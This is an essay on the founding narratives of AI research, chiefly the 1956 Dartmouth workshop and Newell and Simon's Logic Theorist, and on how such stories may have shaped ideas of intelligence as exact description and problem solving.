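# Founding narratives of AI research and their influence on conceptions of intelligence

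## What a founding narrative is and how it could shape ideas of intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things that people need intelligence to do. Most histories date the field to the summer of 1956, when the mathematician John McCarthy and a small group of colleagues held a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. In 2006, for the fiftieth anniversary, the college hung a plaque in the building where they met. The inscription includes a date, four names (McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon) and the claims that the term "artificial intelligence" was first used at the workshop and that the workshop founded a research discipline. It ends with a conjecture from the organisers' funding proposal, that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it.

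A visitor to the building therefore leaves with an account of when the field began, who founded it and what intelligence is. The account is partly imprecise. The organisers had already used the term "artificial intelligence" in their proposal, dated August 1955. The account also omits Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who attended and whose work strongly influenced the field's direction.

The plaque is a short example of a founding narrative, which is a story that members of a field tell about who started it, what they achieved and what their purpose was. AI researchers have several, including one about the workshop, one about a program written over Christmas, and one about a type of machine that critics dismissed and later events vindicated. Such a story may be true, false or selective.

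Writers on technology often call these stories myths, whether or not they are true. In *Imagining the thinking machine*, a study of how people wrote about early AI, Natale and Ballatore adopt the media scholar Vincent Mosco's remark that myths "are not true or false, but living or dead". They also adopt a rule from the sociology of science that researchers should investigate accurate and inaccurate stories in the same way and look for the same kinds of causes behind both. The rule helps researchers avoid studying only the stories they dislike, but anyone who wants to know whether a story has misled people still has to find out what happened.

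### Origin stories as charters

The idea that origin stories have practical uses owes much to anthropology. In *Myth in Primitive Psychology*, Malinowski (1926) drew on his fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands. He thought that the islanders used their sacred stories to support existing arrangements, and he called such a story a "charter". Earlier scholars had treated myths as poetry about nature or as a primitive kind of science, but Malinowski thought the islanders had little wish to explain anything with them.

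His best example is a story in which four animals, each the emblem of a clan, come up one after another from a hole in the ground near the village of Laba'i. The Dog, whose clan originally ranks highest, eats a certain fruit. The Pig calls the Dog low-bred for eating dirt and claims the chieftainship, and the chiefs have come from the Pig's clan ever since. Food taboos are a main sign of rank on the islands, so the Dog's meal lowers its clan's standing. Malinowski found that people constantly used the story when they argued over which clan ranked higher. They appealed to local origin stories in the same way when they quarrelled over land or fishing rights.

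Malinowski also noticed that some stories appeared only after a group had gained power. The islanders held that land belongs to those whose ancestors emerged from it. Sometimes a high-ranking group moved into a village where it had no such ancestors, and the residents could not easily resist. New stories then appeared that reconciled the newcomers' position with this principle. Malinowski judged them "obviously manufactured ad hoc". In science, a successful group may likewise create a founding narrative after it has succeeded, in which case the narrative explains little about how the group succeeded.

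*Müller's Legacy, Broken* (Strenski, 2025) presents Malinowski's view as a theory that myths are tools for sustaining a social order. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) applies this view to Silicon Valley. One origin story it lists is that of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, told as the moment when everything changed. On this reading, technology founders who present themselves as visionary disruptors are advertising and also claiming authority.

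The comparison is only suggestive. Malinowski could watch people use a story in a quarrel, and he explicitly left the myths of societies like his own to others. Schmer-Galunder argues from an interpretation of well-known stories, without fieldwork among engineers.

Some charter-like uses are still easy to find. Dartmouth's website describes the workshop as the birth of the field. Peter Chin, the engineering professor who leads planning for the seventieth anniversary, credits the workshop with turning AI research into "a scientific discipline of its own", in an article by Judith Hertog for the college's alumni magazine. The anniversary's main event, a conference planned for 29–30 October 2026, is meant to connect AI's "founding vision" to a mandate for responsible innovation, according to the college's engineering school. The college's claim to convene such a meeting rests partly on the 1956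 workshop, much as a Trobriand village's claim to its fishing grounds rested on a story about the village's origins.

### Textbooks and the straightened past

Scientists also pass on stories about their past less ceremoniously, through teaching. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists rewrite their textbooks after each revolution in their field's basic theory. Through selection and distortion, the new books present earlier scientists as if they had worked on today's problems by today's standards, so the past seems to lead straight to the present.

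Kuhn's example is the chemist Robert Boyle, whom textbooks credit with the definition of a chemical element. Boyle was paraphrasing a traditional idea in order to argue that elements do not exist. Kuhn called the mistake trivial, but he was troubled that books full of such mistakes give students the impression that concepts have inventors and that each inventor added a piece to what we now know. In his opening chapter, *A Role for History*, he compared an image of science taken from textbooks to an image of a national culture taken from a tourist brochure. He later observed, in a passage that *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes, that science students seldom read the classics of their own field. Many of them learn its history only from textbooks.

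AI has a particular reason to attract this sort of straightening, because its members have pursued two very different approaches under one name.

Symbolic AI treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules. A programmer represents a problem, such as a position in chess or a statement in logic, as a structure of symbols and writes rules for transforming it. The program applies the rules, using some strategy to choose among them, until it reaches an expression that counts as a solution. Newell and Simon held that human minds and digital computers belong to the same class of system because both process symbols in this way. If that is right, the physical make-up of the brain hardly matters to a theory of intelligence. Expert systems, a later branch of symbolic AI, emphasized specialists' knowledge over general methods of reasoning, but their builders still tried to write that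 knowledge down explicitly.

Connectionists build intelligent behaviour from networks of simple units, which are simplified versions of nerve cells and work in parallel. Olazaran explains that researchers train such a network instead of programming it. They collect a representative sample of inputs with the correct outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths, called weights, whenever the network gives a wrong answer. What a network learns about recognising faces, for example, is spread across its weights rather than written by a researcher as a rule. Connectionists are therefore inclined to see intelligence as a skill learned from examples, while symbolic researchers see it as reasoning.

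Today's most prominent AI systems descend from connectionist research and owe little to the methods that dominated AI in the decades after the 1956 workshop. A plaque or textbook that presents a single continuous history from the workshop to the present therefore combines two traditions that were often rivals.

Stories about the past also differ in how they explain progress. A breakthrough account attributes it to a few decisive insights, usually credited to named individuals, while a cumulative account attributes it to many small contributions, tools, data and institutions. The 2012 advance in image recognition can be explained either way, by crediting the people who built AlexNet or by pointing to ImageNet, the collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that made the advance possible.

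Kuhn does not fit neatly on either side. He defined revolutions as episodes in which science does not simply accumulate, and he complained that textbooks hide them behind a smooth accumulation of results. Yet a textbook can make progress look steadier than it was and still credit each step to one person, as the Boyle story does. Later historians' detailed studies of laboratories, instruments and training methods have also weakened Kuhn's own picture of sudden rupture. Founding narratives in AI lean heavily towards the breakthrough account, at least partly because commemorative forms such as plaques have little room for anything else.

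### Four routes from story to belief

A story about the past could affect a researcher's idea of intelligence in at least four ways. Each can operate without the others, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One way a founding narrative can shape ideas of intelligence is by supplying the achievement people picture when they hear the word. If the story starts with a machine proving theorems, intelligence looks like reasoning, and the natural next step is a harder theorem. Intelligence looks more like something learned from enough examples if the field is said to have begun again when a machine learned to label photographs.

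Model examples of intelligence can change, and ideas of intelligence change with them. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, people admired mathematicians such as Gauss and Laplace for how fast they could calculate. By the middle of the nineteenth century, calculation had come to seem almost the opposite of intelligence. The historian Lorraine Daston connects the change to the work of Gaspard de Prony, who broke large calculations into steps so small that people with little education could carry them out. This case supports the link between model examples and ideas of intelligence, but it also shows that both can change without a founding narrative, since the cause here was a new division of labour.

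A founding story can also determine whose judgement counts. Once a field has recognised founders, journalists, officials and students ask them what machines will be able to do, even on matters far from the work that made them famous. *What Was Artificial Intelligence?* (Jansen, 2022), an essay on the stories that AI scientists told themselves and the public, reports that when it was first published in 2002, most AI scientists had studied with one or more of the pioneers. Their deference is understandable, but it is hard to trace to a founding story, because students can pick up a supervisor's opinions directly over years without caring how the field was founded.

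*AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) points out that McCarthy and his colleagues introduced the name "artificial intelligence" to present a research programme and raise money for it. The name also sets the goal of building a thinking machine. McCarthy had recently edited a volume with Shannon titled *Automata Studies*, and that name would not have committed researchers to the same goal.

It is less clear how much the name has constrained researchers. During what AI researchers call winters, when money and confidence ran short, many of them avoided the label, according to Jansen. They continued their work but described it as pattern recognition, machine learning or knowledge-based systems. Funding seems to have influenced whether researchers used the name at least as often as the name influenced their research.

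The last route is through expectations about progress, and Kuhn gave it the most weight. He thought textbooks had done more than any other single aspect of science to fix people's image of how discovery advances a field. People who have learned AI's past as a series of breakthroughs will tend to expect the next advance from a few gifted people, perhaps suddenly, while those who have learned a cumulative account will watch the supply of data and computing power. These expectations affect forecasts more directly than definitions of intelligence, but the two are connected. Someone who believes that one insight started the field can easily believe that one more would complete it, and that belief presupposes that a single insight could capture intelligence.

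### What would count as influence

Many writers claim that such stories matter, but far fewer test the claim. Rehak writes that narratives about AI have consequences for its design, use and regulation. Schmer-Galunder holds that a dominant set of stories makes alternatives unthinkable. Both claims are plausible, but neither author says what evidence would count against them.

Natale and Ballatore come closer to usable evidence. They collected about 1,240 articles from *Scientific American* and about 600 from *New Scientist*, two magazines with many scientists and engineers among their readers, covering roughly 1950 to 1975, and read about 100 from each closely. They found that leading AI researchers themselves promoted the idea of the computer as a thinking machine and treated its current shortcomings as problems that would soon be solved. An earlier view held that journalists spread this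 idea while computer scientists tried to correct it. We can learn from magazine articles who told the story, but not whether it changed anyone's mind, including the researchers' own.

A case must meet three conditions to show influence rather than coincidence, and each of AI's founding stories can be tested against them.

A founding story can only have shaped a belief that came after it. Malinowski's newcomers ruled first and acquired a myth afterwards, which shows that the order can be reversed. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop believed their conjecture about intelligence before there was any founding to tell stories about. If the story influenced anyone, it was people who came later, and evidence of its influence would include views they did not hold before they encountered it.

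The belief also has to survive contrary evidence. Researchers who drop a view of intelligence as soon as results go against it are following the results rather than the story. Ballatore and Natale, in a later chapter on technological failure, argue that failure and controversy have helped to keep the myth of the thinking machine alive. But persistence alone is weak evidence of the story's influence, since some beliefs survive bad results because they are correct. Scientists who resist a new theory also usually trust that the old one will eventually solve its problems, and in Kuhn's view the same trust makes ordinary research possible.

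The last condition, and the hardest to meet, is that funding, hardware or plain success does not offer a better explanation. Jansen notes that the rise and decline of the original symbolic programme roughly match the careers of its founding generation. They also match the Cold War, during which the US Department of Defense, through its research agency ARPA, paid for virtually all university computer science. The dates alone therefore cannot separate the effect of the founders' prestige from that of the department's funding.

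Researchers may come to think that intelligence is learning from examples simply because machines that learn from examples work. Olazaran would object that while a scientific controversy is open, the participants are still deciding which side is technically superior, so superiority cannot explain why one side won. This objection is good when the two sides disagree about what a good result would be, but much weaker when both accepted the same measure in advance and one side then did far better on it.

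Few episodes in the history of AI will fully meet all three conditions. The strongest evidence would come from a period when funding, hardware and results all favored one view of intelligence, but researchers who had learned a founding narrative early in their careers kept believing the opposing view it supported.

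## The Dartmouth workshop and the idea that intelligence can be exactly described

In the usual account, a young mathematics professor named the field of AI, then brought some of the best minds in the country together for a summer to start work on it. Dartmouth's website dates the birth of AI to that summer. The historian Jonnie Penn (2023) points out in *Animo nullius* that the field's most popular textbook does too.

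Retellings for the seventieth anniversary simplify the story further. The organisers of the Dartmouth AI Conference, a business meeting for the college's alumni, write that ten researchers gathered in July 1956. The original plan was for ten, but about twenty people came, most of them briefly. Hertog quotes McCarthy as hoping to have "a model of such a machine" nearly ready to program by the summer of 1956. Minsky wrote that sentence about a particular design from his doctoral research. The error is small, but it makes a specific project look like a promise to build an artificial mind.

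### The proposal and the summer

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to fund a two-month study by ten men. The group would try to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. McCarthy and his colleagues thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer.

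In a June 1955 note that Penn quotes, Warren Weaver, director of the foundation's natural sciences division, told Robert Morison, head of biological and medical research, that he was "very doubtful" the foundation should do anything about the idea. Morison found mathematical models of thought hard to grasp and considered theories of brain function "pre-Newtonian", so he wondered whether a seminar was the right way to make discoveries. In November he nevertheless offered $7,500, which he called a "modest gamble".

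McCarthy later partly blamed the timing of the grant for the workshop's lack of collaboration. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a short recollection, he wrote that the money arrived in December, when most people already had summer plans. Some invitees never came, and almost everyone else stayed for a short time, with visits that did not all overlap. He remembered "no real joint work" and doubted that the group had spent the whole grant. Nobody wrote a report. He also told the writer Pamela McCorduck that the participants had stubbornly pursued the ideas they arrived with, and that he had seen no real exchange of ideas.

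McCarthy warned that he was relying on memory and that the subject needed a historian. The historian Ronald Kline has since studied the foundation's files. According to his account, as Penn summarises it, the foundation halved the funding, some participants dropped out or left after a day, and the research topics sprawled. Only McCarthy, Minsky and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. Daily sessions drew between three and about eight people. *The birth of "A.I."* (Rauner Library, 2026) describes a rolling series of talks with changing participants. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist from MIT, stopped by for a few hours to argue that the brain is a Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer.

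Two groups brought results from working programs, whereas McCarthy wrote that he and Minsky "had theories." Newell, Simon and their colleague Clifford Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had one that learned to play checkers.

### What the conjecture assumes

The organisers proposed to work from the conjecture, now on the plaque, that people can in principle describe any feature of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. This implies that intelligence has features which researchers can study separately, that someone can describe each feature exactly, and that an exact description is enough to build a simulation.

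Some abilities can clearly exist without the others. A chess program on a phone can beat a grandmaster and do nothing else. But the organisers needed the separate solutions to combine into a broader intelligence, and for decades they mostly did not. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Conjoined Twins* (2023), a column in Communications of the ACM, that early researchers hoped a technique for one task, such as playing a board game, would carry over to many other kinds of intellectual work. Newell and Simon's methods did startlingly well on textbook logic but disappointed when they extended them to other problems.

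James Moor, the philosopher who organised the fiftieth-anniversary conference, gave a reason for this in the student newspaper The Dartmouth (*AI conference returns to college after 50 yrs*, 2006). He said that researchers "did some of the hard stuff early", but that some of the easy stuff was almost impossible because it requires background knowledge that people accumulate over a lifetime. If following a simple story draws on most of what a person knows, nobody can describe that ability in isolation. Systems trained on enormous amounts of text have since acquired much of this knowledge all together, without anyone describing it one feature at a time.

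The claim that intelligence can be exactly described is ambiguous. When a researcher trains a network to recognise faces, the training procedure has a short, exact description, and the finished network can be described exactly as a very long list of numbers. Neither description explains what makes a face recognisable in terms that someone could have written down beforehand. Today's systems support the conjecture rather well if an exact description of how to learn is enough, but they do not confirm it if it requires an explanation of that kind. The organisers' wording allows the first reading, since they named "every aspect of learning" ahead of the other features and listed networks of artificial neurons among their seven topics. Symbolic researchers later took on the harder job of describing the abilities themselves.

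The phrase "in principle" also protects the conjecture from refutation, because when a program disappoints, a believer can always reply that nobody has found the right description yet. The organisers took more of a risk when they wrote that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs" rather than a lack of machine capacity. Later progress undermined that judgement, because it required vastly more computing power as well as better programs.

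The organisers reasoned that if a machine can do a job, a programmer can make a computer simulate that machine. This assumes that thinking depends on the pattern of operations and not on the material that carries them out. The assumption is safest for abilities that consist in getting the right answer, because a simulated calculation gives a real sum, while a simulated storm produces no rain. The organisers wrote only "simulate" and did not claim that intelligence as a whole resembles the calculation. Concluding that the machine thinks requires a further argument.

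The conjecture does not mention bodies or social life, but the individual research statements attached to the proposal do consider them. Minsky thought a machine would reach a high level of behaviour only if it formed abstractions of its own movements and matched them to abstractions of what it sensed. Such a machine would tend to build an internal model of its surroundings and try out solutions there before acting. Rochester thought that culture supplies people with procedures for solving many problems, and that originality begins when those procedures fail. Shannon observed that people discussing mechanised intelligence usually jump to proving theorems, writing music or playing chess, and he proposed to start with simple brain models in simple environments instead.

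Still, these statements give simplified accounts of bodies and societies. Minsky's machine has input and output channels, and Rochester treats culture as a set of rules stored in one person's head. McCarthy expected little from applying trial and error directly to sensing and movement, and preferred to study language. Morison had urged the organisers to invite the psychologists Hans-Lukas Teuber and Karl Pribram, if only to keep the group from "speculating too wildly on how the brain might work". They might have objected to some of these simplifications, but according to Penn, no psychologists took part.

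At least one prominent version of the text also omits the research statements. When *AI Magazine* reprinted *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (2006) in the anniversary year, it kept only the conjecture, the seven topics and the organisers' short biographies, for brevity. Readers of the reprint therefore see the general claim about description without Minsky's moving machine or Shannon's remark about theorem proving, which makes the founders look more single-minded than they were.

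### Why the name mattered

While they were planning the summer, McCarthy and Shannon were also editing *Automata Studies*. Shannon wanted a modest title for the book and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the submissions pedestrian, and for the summer project he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". He also wanted some distance from cybernetics, the study of how animals and machines steer themselves towards goals. He thought its focus on analogue feedback was misguided, and he didn't want to accept its leading figure, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or have to argue with him.

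The name "artificial intelligence" came with a narrower idea of thinking than some people already held. In *Giant Brains* (1949), the first popular book on computers, Edmund Berkeley called any machine a mechanical brain if it handled information and flexibly controlled the order of its own operations, and this included a home-made device with two light bulbs. AI researchers reserved the word "thinking" for activities that were hard to program. Simon believed that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it processed a payroll. Haigh calls this a retreat from the more radical idea that every computer already thinks. He notes that if thinking means whatever existing methods cannot yet do, fewer tasks count as AI each time the methods improve. People thought chess needed intelligence, for example, until programs mastered it.

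Haigh argues more broadly that "artificial intelligence" has worked as a brand. Researchers at a few elite institutions used it to connect their work to a lofty goal, attract money and strengthen their position within computer science. The brand came to include older lines of research, and whether work counted as AI depended partly on who did it. In 1968 a team building a robot at the Stanford Research Institute published A*, a method for finding the shortest route, and its inventors became prominent in AI. Edsger Dijkstra had earlier devised a closely related method that had no connection to AI and was never labeled as AI. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, arguing that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near-future.

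Different methods can belong to one field if they serve the same goal, as surgery and vaccination do in medicine, so the variety of AI's techniques does little to show that AI is not a single field. Haigh's better evidence is that the label was applied inconsistently. If two teams solve nearly the same problem in nearly the same way and only one is said to be doing AI, the goal alone cannot determine what counts as AI. A defender could answer that the robot builders did have a different goal. I think that answer has some force for A*, but less for the many techniques that Haigh says were counted as AI or excluded from it because of affiliation and accident.

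Haigh has been turning the argument into a book. He told fellow historians in a January 2025 message, *History of AI series in CACM*, that MIT Press would publish a version of about 50,000 words with the working title *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*. There is no clear sign that it had appeared by early October 2026.

McCarthy gave the name "artificial intelligence" a great deal of credit, writing that the organisations which resisted it longest "didn't contribute much to the subject". But by his own account, Newell and Simon had some of the only working results in 1956 and called their work "complex information processing" for years afterwards, so good research evidently did not require the name. The name probably did help researchers raise support. When McCarthy and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner at MIT in 1958 that they wanted to start an AI laboratory, he was enthusiastic,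 and McCarthy thought that without the workshop they would have met a blank stare.

### Administration, commerce and the brain

Penn thinks the standard story misleads people about where the field's ideas came from. Researchers used the language of brains and neurons, but in his account they borrowed more from theories of how people organise work and trade. Simon and Newell took parts of their theorem-proving program from Simon's 1947 book about decisions in organisations. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early learning network called the perceptron, drew on the economist Friedrich Hayek's theory of decentralised markets. In a 1957 lecture, Simon and Newell traced the computer back to Adam Smith's ideas.

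Penn also argues that patrons made the field possible. McCarthy had never tried to program a computer before 1955, and neither Stanford, where he had been teaching, nor Dartmouth owned a suitable machine. IBM was paying for a computing centre at MIT that colleges across New England could use, and McCarthy became Dartmouth's representative there. That is how he met Rochester, who invited him to spend the summer of 1955 at IBM. Of the twenty or so core participants in the workshop, Penn counts seven with ties to IBM, three to Bell Laboratories, two to the RAND Corporation and twelve to MIT, so some must have had ties to more than one of these institutions. Employers such as IBM and Bell paid their employees' salaries while they attended.

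Penn complains that histories of "founding fathers" describe personalities and ideals instead of access to resources. He compares this to *terra nullius*, the legal fiction that colonised land had belonged to no one, and coins *animo nullius*, "no persons' mind", for similar claims about thought and data. His most concrete example is OpenAI's August 2023 request that a court dismiss a copyright suit by the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors. In it, OpenAI described software that generates natural text as a legitimate advance in a scientific field that seeks to simulate human reasoning. Penn argues that the company was using the field's scientific pedigree to defend its use of other people's writing. OpenAI's description is a brief example of a charter in Malinowski's sense. Penn himself calls his wider parallels with colonialism conjectural.

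His case about resources is strong. Hertog writes that research money dried up when the workshop failed to deliver, but within a decade the AI group at MIT reportedly had an annual budget in the millions. Military funding can explain that growth, but the workshop's modest results cannot. The Rockefeller grant is much weaker evidence that AI closely suited its patrons, since the foundation's officers doubted the project and paid for about half of it. The commercial evidence is also mixed. McCarthy recalled that IBM, AI's most important early corporate host, only tolerated the field in the 1950s, turned against it in 1959 and stayed hostile until about 1983, which covers most of the period in which AI became an academic discipline.

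The claim about ideas fits Simon better than it fits the workshop's organisers. Minsky had written his thesis on neural networks and held a fellowship in mathematics and neurology. Rochester used computers to test theories of the brain, and all three works he cited in his statement are by psychologists. He also gave a technical reason for looking elsewhere, which was that his team had simulated networks of neurons and found "too many unknown links" between what neurons do and how people solve problems. Researchers could have turned from the brain to behaviour because studying the brain had not yet helped them, whatever their patrons preferred. Penn shows that administrative and economic ideas were available and that some founders used them, but not that these ideas outweighed mathematical logic, which was at least as important to McCarthy.

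### What the workshop can take credit for

The standard story can reasonably be defended, and some of the best evidence for it comes from Haigh, a critic of the AI brand. Eleven men received the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in its first decade. Four of them, Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon, had been at Dartmouth in 1956. Between them they founded the three leading American centres for AI, at MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon, all of which still rank at the top.

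The leaders' attendance does not show that the workshop made them leaders. Newell and Simon already had their program when they arrived, and the sociologist James Fleck attributes the four men's long dominance to their hold on military funding after 1963. But the summer had some direct effects. McCarthy took the idea of list processing, a way of storing and linking symbols in a computer's memory, from Newell, Simon and Shaw, and it led to Lisp, a widely used programming language that he started in 1958. Minsky suggested that a program could use a diagram to guide a proof in geometry. Rochester took this up at IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a geometry prover working by 1959. McCarthy called the direct scientific result "meager", though perhaps no more so than that of many conferences, and defended the workshop by pointing to the name "artificial intelligence", which described the field's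 long-term goal.

The *story* of the workshop is harder to credit with the rise of symbolic AI, because it seems to have taken its familiar form too late. Penn thinks McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* probably introduced the phrase "founding fathers" to the field's history in 1979, and the economic historian Philip Mirowski says her book set the template for later histories. Symbolic research had already been dominant for years when the book appeared. The founders' students may well have heard the story earlier in person, but the published account looks more like the origin myths that Malinowski's newcomers told after they had taken power.

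Dartmouth has since changed its emphasis. In 2006 it put the conjecture about exact description on a plaque, but its page for the 2026 conference, *What Must Remain Human?*, describes the founding question of 1956 as whether machines can solve problems once reserved for human minds. The proposal lists solving such problems as one of several aims. That aim suits today's learned systems far better than the conjecture does, because a machine can solve a problem even if no one has described how. The conference page then moves on to where AI should never replace human judgement and who is accountable when it fails.

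Other speakers have kept closer to the old story. Dan Rockmore, a Dartmouth mathematician who interviewed many of the surviving participants in 2006, told Hertog that "AI was born here at Dartmouth". In one of those interviews, Solomonoff bursts out laughing after saying that McCarthy expected them all to work together and "get something really going" by the end. His widow, Grace Solomonoff, has kept his papers from that summer, which Penn used.

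Some historians now want the history of AI to center on different people. Lindquist (2026), in *Weird A.I.*, argues that the mid-century designers of neural networks deliberately made room for intuition, emotion and nonrational thought, whereas standard histories present computing as a project of calculation and control. If that is right, researchers at the time of the workshop already had a rival conception of intelligence, in which exact description was not the goal.

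## The Logic Theorist and intelligence as problem solving

In January 1956, months before the Dartmouth workshop, Herbert Simon told a seminar of six students at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, "Over Christmas Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine." One of the six was Edward Feigenbaum, an engineering undergraduate who later won the Turing Award for his work in AI. In the Computer History Museum's *Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), an interview by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, he recalled that the announcement was baffling. Simon handed out the manual for an IBM 701 computer to show what he meant by a machine. Feigenbaum, who had never seen a computer, read it through the night, and by the end he had decided to stay with Simon instead of looking for an engineering job.

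Feigenbaum calls this a sort of born-again story and says that he has told it in ten different papers and that it happens to be true. Simon quoted the sentence in his autobiography, so there is little reason to doubt that he said it, but this does not establish that he and Newell had a machine.

### What existed that January

Newell, Simon and Clifford Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation in California, had been discussing a chess program. In October 1955 they decided to try geometry instead, then switched to symbolic logic to avoid simulating diagrams and visual perception. Simon gave 15 December as the day the ideas came together. By then he and Newell had a program on paper, the Logic Theorist, written in their own notation, which no computer could run. Carnegie had no computer until the following summer.

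Newell and Simon tested the Logic Theorist by having people act as its components. Simon described the test in his autobiography, in a passage that *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces. One January evening, he and Newell assembled his wife, his three children (aged nine, eleven and thirteen) and some graduate students. Each person received an index card and played one subroutine or piece of the program's memory, acting only when the routine at the next level up called for it. The group proved the theorems that Newell and Simon gave them.

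Turning this into a computer program required Shaw, RAND's staff and RAND's computer, the JOHNNIAC. Shaw implemented a new programming language for it within two or three months, with much guidance from Newell, who communicated with Shaw's office by teletype from his home in Pittsburgh. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) dates the first machine proof to August 1956. Simon's sentence omits Shaw, whom Newell later called the genuine computer scientist of the three.

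The program that Newell and Simon took to Dartmouth that summer was therefore not yet fully running on any machine. Even specialists sometimes repeat a neater version of events. In *Executable Archaeology*, an earlier paper with the same main title, Shrager (2026) wrote in the introduction that the pair had brought a running system, but in the historical section that it was not yet running. Physics Today's *Herbert A. Simon* (2016) includes Shaw in the team but describes the program as proving theorems in geometry, a subject the three men had dropped.

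David Moews has since run the version that Newell and Simon published in 1956, probably the first time it had run on a computer. As printed, it went into an endless loop because it tried to replace a variable with an expression containing that variable. It also reported whether it had found a proof but could not print one. Simon's family presumably avoided the endless loop, since people following a written rule tend to notice when it is getting them nowhere. The success of that January evening is therefore weaker evidence for the program than it appears.

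### How the program finds a proof

*Principia Mathematica*, by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, tries to derive mathematics from a few logical axioms. Its early theorems concern statements joined by "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→). A computer could in principle prove such a theorem by deriving consequences of the axioms until it reached the theorem, but the number of consequences grows too quickly for this to be practical. The Logic Theorist instead starts from the theorem and works backward.

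The Logic Theorist first tries substitution, checking whether it can turn an axiom or an earlier theorem into the target by replacing variables. If it can, the proof is finished. Otherwise it uses detachment or chaining to find an easier problem whose solution would prove the target. Detachment relies on the rule that *q* follows from *p* and *p* → *q*. To prove *q*, the program looks for a known theorem of the form *p* → *q* and then tries to prove *p*. Chaining relies on the rule that *p* → *r* follows from *p* → *q* and *q* → *r*. To prove *p* → *r*, the program can start from a known theorem *p* → *q* and try to prove *q* → *r*, or start from a known theorem *q* → *r* and try to prove *p* → *q*.

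Theorem 2.01 needs only substitution and a definition. It states that (*p* → ¬*p*) → ¬*p*, or in words, that a statement which implies its own negation is false. The program compares this with the axiom (*p* ∨ *p*) → *p*. For the right-hand sides to agree, the *p* of the axiom has to become ¬*p*, and the proof follows:

1. The axiom is (*p* ∨ *p*) → *p*.
2. Putting ¬*p* for *p* throughout gives (¬*p* ∨ ¬*p*) → ¬*p*.
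3. *Principia* defines *p* → *q* as ¬*p* ∨ *q*. With ¬*p* in the place of *q*, the definition makes ¬*p* ∨ ¬*p* the same statement as *p* → ¬*p*.
4. Replacing the left-hand side accordingly gives (*p* → ¬*p*) → ¬*p*, which is the theorem.

When Shrager ran a 1963 version of the program on this theorem, it found the proof after two attempts at substitution. Harder theorems lead to subproblems, which lead to further subproblems, most of them dead ends. The 1956 program therefore stops taking up new subproblems once it has made more than fifty attempts at substitution. Newell and Simon's report of that year, *The Logic Theory Machine*, contrasts such heuristic methods, or rules of thumb, with the systematic algorithms that programmers ordinarily used. A heuristic saves effort but may miss a solution. Newell had learned about heuristics at Stanford from the mathematician George Pólya. Simon called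 them "the art of guided search" in a memoir of Newell published by the National Academy of Sciences (2024).

The Logic Theorist, running on the JOHNNIAC, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia*. Newell, Shaw and Simon described these runs in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957). For each proof, the program could use every earlier theorem in the book, including those it had failed to prove, so it benefited from the order in which Whitehead and Russell arranged them. Its methods cannot prove theorem 2.13, *p* ∨ ¬¬¬*p*, so at least one failure was inevitable. Shrager's revived version seemed to prove this theorem, and he judged his results consistent with the original's behaviour. But Moews and Shrager later traced the proof to an invalid chaining rule in the 1963 code.

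For theorem 2.85 the program found a shorter and more direct proof than the one in *Principia*. Simon showed it to Russell, who was delighted. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* declined a short article that listed the Logic Theorist as a co-author. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, a college course site, the journal did not want a paper co-written by a machine. Others report that the editors thought a new proof of an elementary theorem was not worth printing. The second explanation is at least as plausible, and it shows that logicians considered the theorem trivial, while Simon cared about who had found the proof.

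### From the office to the mind

Simon later wrote that, with the Logic Theorist, he and Newell had solved the mind–body problem by explaining how a system made of matter can have the properties of mind. Newell, Shaw and Simon also proposed the program as a model of how people solve problems. They studied people working on logic problems and added the methods they observed to the model, notably means–ends analysis, in which the solver compares the present situation with the goal and picks a step that reduces the difference. They then built the General Problem Solver, which separated this method from any particular subject.

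In this conception, intelligence belongs to a single mind that searches for the solution to a well-defined problem. Someone else has already set the axioms, the permitted steps and the goal, and it is clear whether the solver has succeeded. The solver does not have to notice the problem, decide whether it is worth solving, or persuade anyone that the answer is right.

Much of this picture came from Simon's work on administration. Simon thought that real officials have neither the time nor the information to compare all the options and pick the best, as economists usually described, so they search until they find one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. In a companion paper he argued that the surroundings in which people decide explain much of what they do. He later illustrated this with an ant on a beach, whose path looks complicated only because the ant has to walk around the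 grains of sand. Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that both papers are seminal for AI but that AI researchers never read them, because they belong to another field's literature.

The Logic Theorist works much like Simon's official. It accepts the first proof it finds without looking for the shortest, and it gives up when it reaches its limit of effort. On the evening of the index cards it even resembled a small office, in which each person knew one job and took orders from the level above. These parallels support Penn's claim that Simon carried ideas about organisations into AI. They also make the mind in Simon's theory look less like a single unit, since its parts divide the work as clerks do. Ideas from AI were soon applied to organisations as well. Feigenbaum and two Carnegie colleagues, Richard Cyert and James March, programmed a simulation of two rival can manufacturers setting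 prices and quantities, and compared it with what the companies had done.

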